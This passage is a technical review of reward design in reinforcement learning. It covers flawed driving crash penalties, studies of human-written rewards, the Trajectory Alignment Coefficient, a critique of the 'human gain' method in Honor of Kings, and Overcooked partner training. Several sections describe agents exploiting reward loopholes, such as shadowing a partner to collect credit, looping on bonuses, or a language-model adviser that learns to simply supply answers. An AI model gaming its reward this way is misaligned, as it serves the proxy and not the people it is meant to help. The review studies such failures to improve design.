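which is zero when q is 1/6. This reward therefore favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To move the break-even point to one trip in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a crash from 50 to 9,990.

Knox and colleagues did the same for the nine published rewards and converted the results into kilometres per crash. At the break-even point in the example, the car completes five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and the crash comes halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages, by the researchers' rough estimate. Under the strictest of them, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still rank above a parked car. (One of the nine was for a racing video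 game, which nobody should hold to the standards of a public road.)

Designers set lenient penalties for crashes because a driving agent that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Someone designing a robot carer faces the same problem, because a heavy penalty for pressing too hard can teach a clumsy robot to keep away from the person.

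### Four numbers in a grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people write reward functions, whereas the driving study examined finished ones. The researchers recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had worked with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth class on it. More than half were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to train the best agent they could and received $40, plus $10 if the agent finished in the top ten.

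The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

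The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the simplest correct reward, which copies the score, and the reward a participant wrote.

| State | Simplest correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

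A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that goes for food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points. It then loses 9 points on the way to the water and earns 3 for drinking and walking back. That makes 4 points in 29 steps, or about 0.14 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that stays at the water earns up to 0.3 per step, and still averages 0.17 if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

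Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked the states by how good they were, as if the reward graded each state on its own. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet chose a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The bonus for handing over plates, described in the first section, fails in the same way.

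To test the final rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each one and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the simplest correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed and 16 (53%) failed, even though the task involved just four numbers and a known score. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who got only easy layouts might have seen no sign of the fault.

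Participants also made the task harder than necessary. Every available algorithm could learn from the simplest correct reward, but 97% of participants added something to speed up learning. They tried about four different rewards on average. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Overfitting a reward to one algorithm

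Even a reward that describes the task correctly may work well only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than another reward with the algorithm and settings the designer tried, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. These settings include the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

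They tested this with 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, training ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) directly. They ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the rankings of the rewards before and after had a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on which of two rewards was better in 53 or 54% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a tau of 0.11. A designer who picked the best reward under one setting would therefore have learned almost nothing about which was best under another.

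Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on each of 107 participant-written rewards with four algorithms. Only one pair of algorithms, PPO and A2C, ranked the rewards with a tau above 0.2. With DDQN, one reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training games, or about 46 per game. With A2C, the same reward led to a total of 107 over 5,000 games. The gap narrowed in 30 further runs but remained large.

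The participants' choices showed the same weakness. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward that each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. A margin of only four steps per game counted as better, so this is a fairly strict test of a designer, but some of the differences were much larger. One participant rejected a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that produced 1,031.

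Overfitting a reward to one algorithm makes it hard to compare helpful agents fairly. If a team tunes a human reward while training with its own algorithm, a rival algorithm trained on the same reward starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, a fixed one that defines the task and another that designers can tune like any other setting to help the agent learn. Researchers would then judge every agent by the fixed reward.

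### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Trial and error requires training an agent for every version of the reward, and the result depends on the algorithm. Muslimani and colleagues propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks a set of behaviours, the reward's returns provide a second ranking of the same set, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree. (A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one run.) The formula is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

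σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of behaviours that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

Most people would rank four behaviours from the driving example in this order, from best to worst: a safe trip, staying parked, a drive with a one-in-ten chance of a crash, and a certain crash. The reward gives them expected returns of 10, 0, 4 and −50, which puts the risky drive above staying parked. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The next table shows the effect of a larger crash penalty.

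| Return for a crash | Expected return of the risky drive | Pairs in the right order, wrong order, tied | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5, 0, 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6, 0, 0 | 1 |

A coefficient of 1 applies only to the behaviours in the set. With a return of −100 for a crash, a drive with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing has an expected return of 8.9, far above the return for staying parked. If the person still prefers to stay parked, adding that drive to the set puts one of the ten pairs in the wrong order and lowers the coefficient to 0.8. The formula also gives every pair the same weight, so reversing two almost identical trips lowers the coefficient as much as ranking a likely crash above staying safely at home.

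The designer therefore needs to know which behaviours to show the person. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing behaviours that look clearly different. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 runs correlated at 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and using 25 runs raised the correlation to 0.93. A task with more ways to fail would probably need more runs.

### Practitioners with and without the score

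Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants had to satisfy an expert, and could consult the expert's ranking of 12 runs alongside videos. Each person worked under three conditions: seeing only the two rewards, seeing the rewards with their coefficients, and seeing the rewards, their coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings.

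When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the chart as well. Muslimani and colleagues report a 41% improvement, a relative figure; the success rate rose by about 30 percentage points. Participants' average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart, which the researchers describe as a 1.5-times reduction.

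Without help, 55% of participants did no better than chance at telling the good rewards from the bad. Yet in 11 of the 12 pairs, the good reward trained agents that avoided hunger for roughly 30 to 52 steps out of 200, while the bad one trained agents that avoided it for fewer than two.

The improvement is easier to explain because the expert was simulated. The researchers generated the ranking from the game's own score and judged participants' choices by the same score, so the coefficient pointed towards the right answer. A real person's preferences might be less consistent. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excluded the time a real expert would spend ranking the runs.

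A second study came closer to the work of reward design. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The weights covered progress towards the landing pad, speed, tilt, leg contact with the ground, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. This time a real person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of those pairs.

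Whenever participants changed a weight, they could see whether the preferred clip in each pair now had the higher return. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the spacecraft landed on the pad.

| Group | Adjustments | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
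| | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |
| | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| With the coefficient | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
| | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |

Participants who saw the coefficient had an average success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for those who didn't, and reported about 30% less workload. The difference in success was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and one person accounted for all of the success in the group without the coefficient. Participants who saw the coefficient made only slightly fewer adjustments, averaging 44 compared with 50 for the others.

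A high coefficient did not guarantee a good reward. One reward with a coefficient of 0.62 led to perfect landings, while another with 0.68 led to none. Three participants made basic mistakes. Two chose weights that rewarded the spacecraft for moving away from the pad, and the third, after 79 adjustments, rewarded it for crashing. None of their agents ever landed on the pad.

The game's built-in reward led to landings on the pad every time, so good weights do exist. Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the eight weights directly to the 148 comparisons, which requires people to judge clips instead of choosing numbers. Agents trained on those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on the weights chosen by the six people who saw the coefficient.

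### Adding a partner

None of these studies measures how much effort it takes to write a reward for an agent with a human partner, or how often designers get one wrong. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, timed people as they wrote rewards, but in one of the tasks the agent crossed a grid alone. The samples are small, and most of the people whom Booth and colleagues observed were students who had an hour. A professional team with several months might do better, though the flawed driving rewards came from research teams who had published in respected venues.

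The habit of judging each moment separately would probably carry over to human rewards, because it comes from misunderstanding how rewards add up. Invalid rewards are also harder to identify when the agent has a human partner. Booth and colleagues could identify them because Hungry-Thirsty has a definite score, and they acknowledge that their method would not readily work without one. No such score exists for how well an agent has served a particular person, so the designer has to rely on the partner's reports or on watching the agent.

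Even when people watch an agent, they can disagree about how well it behaves. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two researchers rated videos of trained agents, including robots in the Assistax simulator. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally, which is closer to what a person receiving help would care about.

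A human reward can also overfit to the partner used in training. For example, the weight α that Gao and colleagues tuned with a simulated partner may work less well with a real player. Designers could check for this by retraining and testing with different partners, much as Booth and colleagues did with different algorithms.

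## Crediting the agent only for what it adds

Adding a human reward to the task reward can produce an agent that stays close to its partner and neglects the task. Gao and colleagues saw this in Honor of Kings and concluded that the agent was getting credit for things its partner would have achieved anyway, so they designed a method that subtracts that credit. People liked the resulting agent much more than the original, but the subtraction may not be the reason.

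### An agent that never left its partner's side

Gao and colleagues started from Wukong, an existing agent that was trained only to win and can easily beat strong players. They fine-tuned a copy on the combined objective from the first section, which includes the human reward for kills, highlights, participation and resources. The copy's training partner was JueWu-SL, a program that stands in for a human player and plays at the level of the top 1%.

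This direct-addition agent helped the simulated partner do better on all four of the players' goals, but the team won far fewer matches. The agent followed its partner throughout the game, apparently to raise the partner's participation and highlights. Gao and colleagues left it out of their tests with people because its win rate was "extremely low".

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that a partner can reach some goals alone, and the agent then receives the human reward whatever it was doing. They add in their slides that an agent exploring at random will easily come across such goals. If the agent is standing nearby when its partner makes a double kill, it collects the reward and may learn to stand nearby.

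They mention another remedy, carefully reshaping the human reward, but reject it in one sentence because it "heavily relies on domain knowledge and expertise". They give no evidence for this and don't test a reshaped reward.

The claim is plausible, though. A designer could reward a highlight only if the agent had contributed to it, for example by healing the partner or injuring the enemy in the previous few seconds. They would then have to decide how many seconds to allow, and whether distracting a second enemy counts. A penalty for following would need an exception for escorting a weak partner through dangerous parts of the map. Each revision would also take a lot of compute to test. Fine-tuning an agent took 40 hours on 288 graphics processors, so each new version at that scale would use 11,520 processor-hours.

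### Subtracting what the partner would get anyway

Gao and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages. The first two steps below make up the first stage.

1. The original agent plays with the partner, and a network learns to predict the partner's return from the current situation. This prediction, V₀(s), is the partner's expected return without any deliberate help.
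2. The designers freeze V₀ so that it can't change as the agent improves.
3. A new copy of the agent plays with the same partner. After each action, the algorithm calculates the human gain, Δ = G_H − V₀(s), where G_H is the partner's actual return.
4. A second network learns the average positive gain in each state, D(s). It trains only on samples in which the gain was above zero.
5. The algorithm updates the agent's policy with the weight A + α(Δ − D(s)), where A is the ordinary advantage on the task reward.

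Suppose the partner can expect a return of 6 with the original agent, and positive gains in this state average 2. The table shows how the method treats three possible outcomes.

| Partner's return | Human gain | Human part of the weight, before α |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −3 |

In the second row, the partner does better than with the original agent, but the action still gets a negative weight because the agent usually helps more. The method therefore pushes the agent to help more than it does on average.

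The agent can't see the partner's policy, so another network summarises the partner's recent behaviour and passes the summary to the policy and to both prediction networks. Training only with the simulated partner made the agent worse at winning, so Gao and colleagues used all-agent teams for half of the training. A switch sets whether the agent should help or just play to win. Training V₀ added 12 hours to the 40 hours of fine-tuning, on a cluster that also had 49,600 processor cores.

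The switch is also useful after training. Gao and colleagues set it to "help" when the agent's estimate of the team's prospects was above a threshold, and to "win" otherwise. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced the partner's success at their own goals. They suggest choosing the threshold to suit the player.

### Simulated partners and real players

Each agent first played 10,000 games with the simulated partner, against a fixed team of four Wukong agents and another copy of the simulated player. The human-gain agent improved the partner's results on all four goals and did better than the direct-addition agent on most of them. Its win rate was only slightly below Wukong's. It also followed its partner more than Wukong did, although Gao and colleagues judged most of this following useful.

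They then tested Wukong and the human-gain agent with the 30 players whose votes had determined the goals. Each person played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type they had. The researchers raised the agents' total delay from 193 to 320 milliseconds to make their reactions more human.

| Measure | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, human gain | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, human gain |
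|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating: reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Rating: help with goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Rating: gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
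| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups rated their gaming experience with the human-gain agent above 3 on a 5-point scale, where 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. Players in the top 30% also did better on all four goals with this agent than top 1% players did with Wukong. In one match, a player wanted to kill a monster for its resources, and the human-gain agent left it alone. In the same situation, Wukong competed for the monster and took it.

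The drop in win rate is less certain than the rise in ratings. The percentages are consistent with each player playing ten matches with each agent, which would mean 129 wins out of 300 with Wukong and 115 out of 300 with the human-gain agent. If the matches were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Some loss is still likely, because the much larger simulation also showed a small loss.

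Other features of the test probably favoured the human-gain agent. The instructions told players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, but Wukong wasn't trained to do this. The measured goals also closely match the items in the human reward.

More importantly, Wukong had no human reward, so the test with people supports training an agent on a human reward but doesn't show whether subtracting V₀ improved the result. The only evidence that it did is the simulated comparison with the direct-addition agent.

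### Why the subtraction leaves the goal unchanged

A short calculation, which Gao and colleagues do not make, casts doubt on their explanation. Their algorithm is a policy-gradient method. After each sampled action, such a method finds the change to the policy that would make the action more likely, written ∇log π(a|s), and moves the policy in that direction by an amount proportional to a weight. A positive weight makes the action more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

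Now subtract from every weight some number b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. The average effect of this is

Σ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇(1) = 0,

where the sums run over all the actions available in the state. The first step uses the fact that π∇log π equals ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, which never changes. Subtracting b(s) can make individual updates larger or smaller, but it has no effect on their average.

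The two methods use these weights for the partner's return:

- direct addition: G_H − V_H(s), where V_H is the partner's expected return with the current agent
- human gain: G_H − V₀(s) − D(s)

The terms each method subtracts depend only on the state. The networks also use the partner's past behaviour, but the agent's next action can't change that. So for any given policy, both methods have the same expected update, and they optimise the same objective, G + α·G_H.

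This also changes how to understand the flaw described in the first section. An agent that stands still while its partner takes the coin receives the full human reward, but if the partner would have taken the coin anyway, the agent would have received the same reward for any other action. V_H(s) already includes that reward, so direct addition subtracts it too. On average, the human reward then doesn't favour any action, and the task reward determines what the agent learns.

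### Helping or ignoring in a single state

For example, an agent can either help its partner, who then always gets a reward of 1, or ignore the partner, who then gets 1 with probability 0.6. The original agent always ignored the partner, so V₀ is 0.6. The new agent currently helps half the time, so V_H is 0.8.

The gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when the partner succeeds and −0.6 when the partner fails. The average positive gain is therefore 0.4, and the human-gain method subtracts 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 in total. The last column shows the result if the algorithm also discarded every sample without a positive gain.

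| What happens | How often | Weight, direct addition | Weight, human gain | Weight, human gain with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent helps, partner succeeds | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent ignores, partner succeeds | 30% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent ignores, partner fails | 20% | −0.8 | −1 | Discarded |
| Average push towards helping | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row assumes a policy with one adjustable number, and raising that number makes the agent more likely to help. When the agent helps half the time, each sample moves the number by half the sample's weight, up if the agent helped and down if it ignored its partner. With direct addition, the three kinds of sample contribute 0.05, −0.03 and 0.08, for a total of 0.1. With human gain, the whole 0.1 comes from samples where the agent ignored its partner and the partner failed.

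Discarding those cases would leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Judging actions by their average gain instead of by single outcomes would not fix this, because the average gain from ignoring the partner is exactly zero. The algorithm would discard every instance of ignoring, and helping would still have a weight of zero.

Discarding negative gains could also make an agent reckless. Suppose a risky action changes the partner's return by +2 or −5 with equal probability, while a safe one always adds 0.5. If the agent chooses each half the time, the average positive gain is 1. Because the algorithm discards the risky action's failures and subtracts this average from the remaining gains, the risky action gets a weight of +1 when it succeeds, while the safe action gets −0.5.

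It matters a great deal whether Gao and colleagues discard such samples when they update the policy, and their two versions differ on this. In the January 2024 preprint, they write that they filter out samples without a positive gain both when updating the policy and when training the gain network, but their formula for the policy update has no filter. In the conference version, they apply the filter only when training the gain network. The detailed algorithm in both versions updates the policy on every sample. The published method therefore almost certainly keeps these samples in the policy update, so the baseline argument applies to it.

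### Other explanations for the difference

The direct-addition agent still did much worse in simulation, possibly because the human reward favoured following. That reward includes the share of players taking part in a team fight. If the share counts the agent, the agent can raise the score by joining every fight its partner starts. Following would then bring a real human gain, so subtracting V₀ would not discourage it, and a designer would have to reshape the participation item.

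The weight α may also have put the direct-addition agent at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues tuned α with the human-gain agent and then used the same value for both agents. Too large an α made even the human-gain agent lose more matches, so the direct-addition agent might have done better with a smaller one. Similarly, rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiments worked with one algorithm and failed with another.

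Two methods with the same average update can still learn differently because each update uses a limited number of samples. In the single-state example, 30% of the updates under direct addition push the agent towards ignoring its partner because the partner happened to succeed alone, while no updates under human gain do. The misdirected updates resemble the false credit that Gao and colleagues describe, but they are noise that averages out with enough data, not a flaw in the objective. Overall, though, human gain is noisier in this example, with an update variance of 0.04 compared with 0.03 for direct addition.

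Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that such differences can decide what an agent ends up doing. They trained agents to choose between three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using two baselines that produced equally noisy updates. Some agents with the lower baseline settled permanently on the option worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher one found the best option. A low baseline makes most actions look better than expected, so the agent repeats whatever it tried first. For instance, choosing the 0.7 option gets a weight of 0.5 and becomes more likely if the baseline is 0.2, but gets a weight of −0.15 and becomes less likely if the baseline is 0.85. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise cites early evidence that avoiding premature commitment may matter more than reducing noise.

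If the human-gain method's networks are accurate, its baseline is never lower than direct addition's, because the average of the positive gains can't be below the average of all gains. In the single-state example, the baseline is 1 for the human-gain method and 0.8 for direct addition. The direct-addition agent may therefore have committed to following before it had properly tried anything else. But direct addition uses the standard baseline, the expected return, which was already high enough for an agent to find the best option in Chung and colleagues' example. Chung and colleagues also found that agents with higher baselines explored so much in a four-room maze that they never fully settled on the best route.

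The baseline argument also assumes a plain policy-gradient update, while Gao and colleagues used a version called PPO, which limits how far the policy can move at once. PPO stops raising the probability of an action with a positive weight once the action is 20% more likely than before, and stops lowering the probability of one with a negative weight once it is 20% less likely. Their variant also ignores actions with negative weights that have become more than three times as likely. Changing the baseline can turn a small positive weight negative. A different limit then applies, so the average update is no longer guaranteed to be the same.

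A further difference may come from how the algorithm estimates returns. Wukong's training used generalized advantage estimation, which relies on actual rewards in the near future and increasingly on a network's predictions later. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows that this is the same as potential-based shaping with the predicted value as the potential, followed by a steeper discount. With the settings that Gao and colleagues list, the discount factor falls from 0.998 to about 0.948, so actual rewards count mostly over the next 20 or so steps instead of the next 500.

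Because of the steeper discount, the potentials don't cancel exactly, so the choice of prediction network can affect what the agent learns. If the human-gain method used V₀ here, it would predict the partner's distant future as if the original agent were about to take over again. Direct addition would instead base its prediction on games in which the agent keeps following its partner. Gao and colleagues don't specify which network they used for this step.

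Training the direct-addition agent with several values of α, and then with the higher baseline, would distinguish between some of these explanations. Gao and colleagues did neither, and no other group seems to have published a replication.

### Similar methods for language models

In the closest recent experiment, the partner is a language model. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a small language model to advise another model on multi-step tasks, such as answering a question that draws on several documents. They kept the advised model's weights fixed, as the partner's policy was in Honor of Kings. The adviser's reward depended only on whether the advised model succeeded at the task.

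In their main method, the adviser writes 16 pieces of advice for the same situation, and the algorithm compares the result of each with the group's average. It does not subtract the success the model would have had without advice. On one set of questions, the advised model's success rate rose from 21.6% to 46.9%. A helper can therefore learn from its partner's results without that subtraction, although this adviser had no task reward of its own to neglect.

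Polezhaev and colleagues also tried replacing the group average with the success rate without advice, which is close to subtracting V₀. They point out that the change leaves the average update the same, for the reason given above, but may matter once the algorithm limits the size of its updates. In the run they plotted, this version improved early and later fell behind. The test used only 20 tasks and had no measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't establish which version is better.

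They suggest that the pattern arises because much of the advice is harmful early in training, so comparing it with no advice gives it a negative weight. Later, nearly all the advice is better than none, so even the weaker suggestions get positive weights. Gao and colleagues' second network addresses this by also subtracting the average positive gain, which should rise as the agent gets better at helping.

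Polezhaev and colleagues found another problem that subtraction can't solve. When a task needs only one step, the adviser can learn to work out the answer itself and tell the other model to copy it. Subtracting what the model would have achieved alone still leaves a gain, because copying the answer does improve the model's result. The same would be true for a person who wanted to solve the problem without being told the answer, unless the human reward included a term for independence.

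Other researchers measure contributions within teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the team's reward minus the reward the team would get if that agent were removed and the others stayed fixed. If the agent's actions don't influence the others, the subtracted amount doesn't depend on those actions, so the baseline argument applies here too. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. It combines this credit with separate rewards for the final answer and for tool use. These methods divide the reward for a shared task and don't deal with a partner who has their own goals.

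### What the designer still has to write

The human-gain agent and the direct-addition agent used a hand-written human reward with the same items and weights. At best, the human-gain method removes the need to reshape that reward after the agent misbehaves. Gao and colleagues also had to choose α, decide how much of the training to spend with the simulated partner, and set the threshold for helping.

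Mistakes in the human reward carry over to the gain. For example, the health item gives very little for healing a partner who is close to death, and subtracting the partner's expected return does not increase the reward for that rescue.

The method also requires a partner for the agent to train with. Gao and colleagues had a program that could play like a top 1% player, and they estimated V₀ from its games. The agent still helped people in the top 30%, which suggests that a single simulated partner can be enough when players want similar things. But someone designing an agent for a new task may have neither a realistic simulated partner nor a capable agent to start from.

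Human gain may be more useful for evaluating an agent than for training one, because it shows whether a partner does better than before. But the result depends on the original agent. Wukong competed with its teammates for monsters, so an agent that merely stopped doing so would show a positive gain. It would not show that gain if the original agent had not competed for them.

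## Training against many possible human rewards

Gao and colleagues wrote one human reward and trained their agent with one simulated partner. Designers can instead set up a range of possible human rewards, train a simulated partner on each, and then train one agent to work with all of these partners. If a real person behaves like one of them, the agent will already have had some practice with that behavior. Researchers have tested this idea mostly in a cooking game.

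### Overcooked and its bonuses

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, no matter who did the work. A game usually lasts 400 steps.

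The standard way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. Self-play agents also develop habits that work only with their copies. In one kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues' agents learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top pot.

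Carroll and colleagues got better results by recording people playing together, training a model to imitate them, and training an agent with that model. In tests with 60 real players, this agent beat the self-play methods in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. But it required recordings of people for every kitchen, which the methods below don't need.

An untrained agent almost never completes a soup by chance, so designers add bonuses for the steps along the way. Carroll and colleagues rewarded putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking, and picking up soup with a dish. They reduced these bonuses to zero over the course of training. Later researchers give slightly different versions of the list:

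| Event | You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* | Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an onion | 3 | – |
| Putting an onion in the pot | 3 | 3 |
| Picking up an empty dish | – | 3 |
| Picking up the finished soup | 5 | 5 |
| Serving the soup (task reward) | 20 | 20 |

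In Yu and colleagues' version, three onions, a dish and a finished soup earn 17 points in bonuses, almost as much as serving the soup. These bonuses aren't potential-based, so a cook could collect 3 points each time it takes a dish, puts it down and takes another, like the agent in the first section that kept passing a plate back and forth. Carroll and colleagues' condition that soup must be cooking makes this harder, and fading out the bonuses removes the incentive by the end of training.

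### A partner with a hidden reward

Before Yu and colleagues' work, several methods had extended self-play by training an agent with a pool of different partners, but all of those partners pursued the task reward. Yu and colleagues show why this is a problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Both soups earn 20 points, but the tomatoes are further away, and a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing. Every partner in one such pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions and ruined it.

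Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, uses a game with two rewards. The agent maximises the task reward, while the partner maximises a hidden reward that the agent has no access to. Training has five steps:

1. The designers list events that a person might like or dislike and draw a random weight for each. The hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events that occur.
2. They train a partner on this reward together with a temporary agent that pursues the task reward. The aim is a Nash equilibrium between the two. They repeat the first two steps 36 times.
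3. They keep the 18 partners whose behaviour differs most.
4. They add 18 partners trained on the task reward, some taken from earlier stages of training so that the pool includes weaker players.
5. They train the final agent on the task reward, with partners drawn at random from these 36. The agent's network has a memory, so its actions can depend on what its partner has done so far in the game.

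In the three kitchens that have only onions, the weights come from these values:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Serving a soup | −10, 0 |
| Task reward | 0, 1 |

This gives 216 possible rewards, half of which ignore the task reward. One possible partner is rewarded for filling pots and penalised for serving, so it leaves the serving to the agent. Another earns points only for taking onions from the dispenser and may cover the counters with them. Such a loophole would ruin a single hand-written human reward that the agent had to maximise, but here it only adds an odd partner to the pool, so individual mistakes matter less.

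Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so the third step is necessary. Yu and colleagues count how often each event occurs in a partner's games and divide by the highest count any partner has for that event. The difference between two partners is the sum of the gaps between their scaled counts. Suppose partner A places 20 onions per game and serves no soups, B places 18 and serves 1, and C places 2 and serves 10. A and B differ by 2/20 + 1/10 = 0.2, while A and C differ by 18/20 + 10/10 = 1.9. Starting from A, the algorithm would add C before B.

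In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the final agent played with a model that imitates people. Keeping all 36 of these partners in training and adding the 18 ordinary ones lowered its score from 107.4 to 80.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates hurt training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an agent trained with the same unfiltered 36 and no ordinary partners scored 94.0.

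### Every behaviour fits some reward

Yu and colleagues support their approach with a lemma. For any policy that depends only on the current state of the game, the lemma guarantees a hidden reward for which the two-reward game has an equilibrium where the partner follows exactly that policy. This seems to imply that hidden rewards can represent any consistent way of playing.

Taken literally, the lemma is almost trivial, because if the hidden reward is zero for everything, every partner policy is equally good. The proof avoids this solution by also rewarding the partner for varying its actions, so that a reward of zero would lead to random play. To build a suitable reward, the proof starts with the policy π that the partner should follow, finds the agent's best response to π, and treats that response as part of the environment. The problem is then to find a reward under which π is the best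 policy for a single learner.

If the partner ignores the future and the bonus for variety has a weight of 1, this reward is simply

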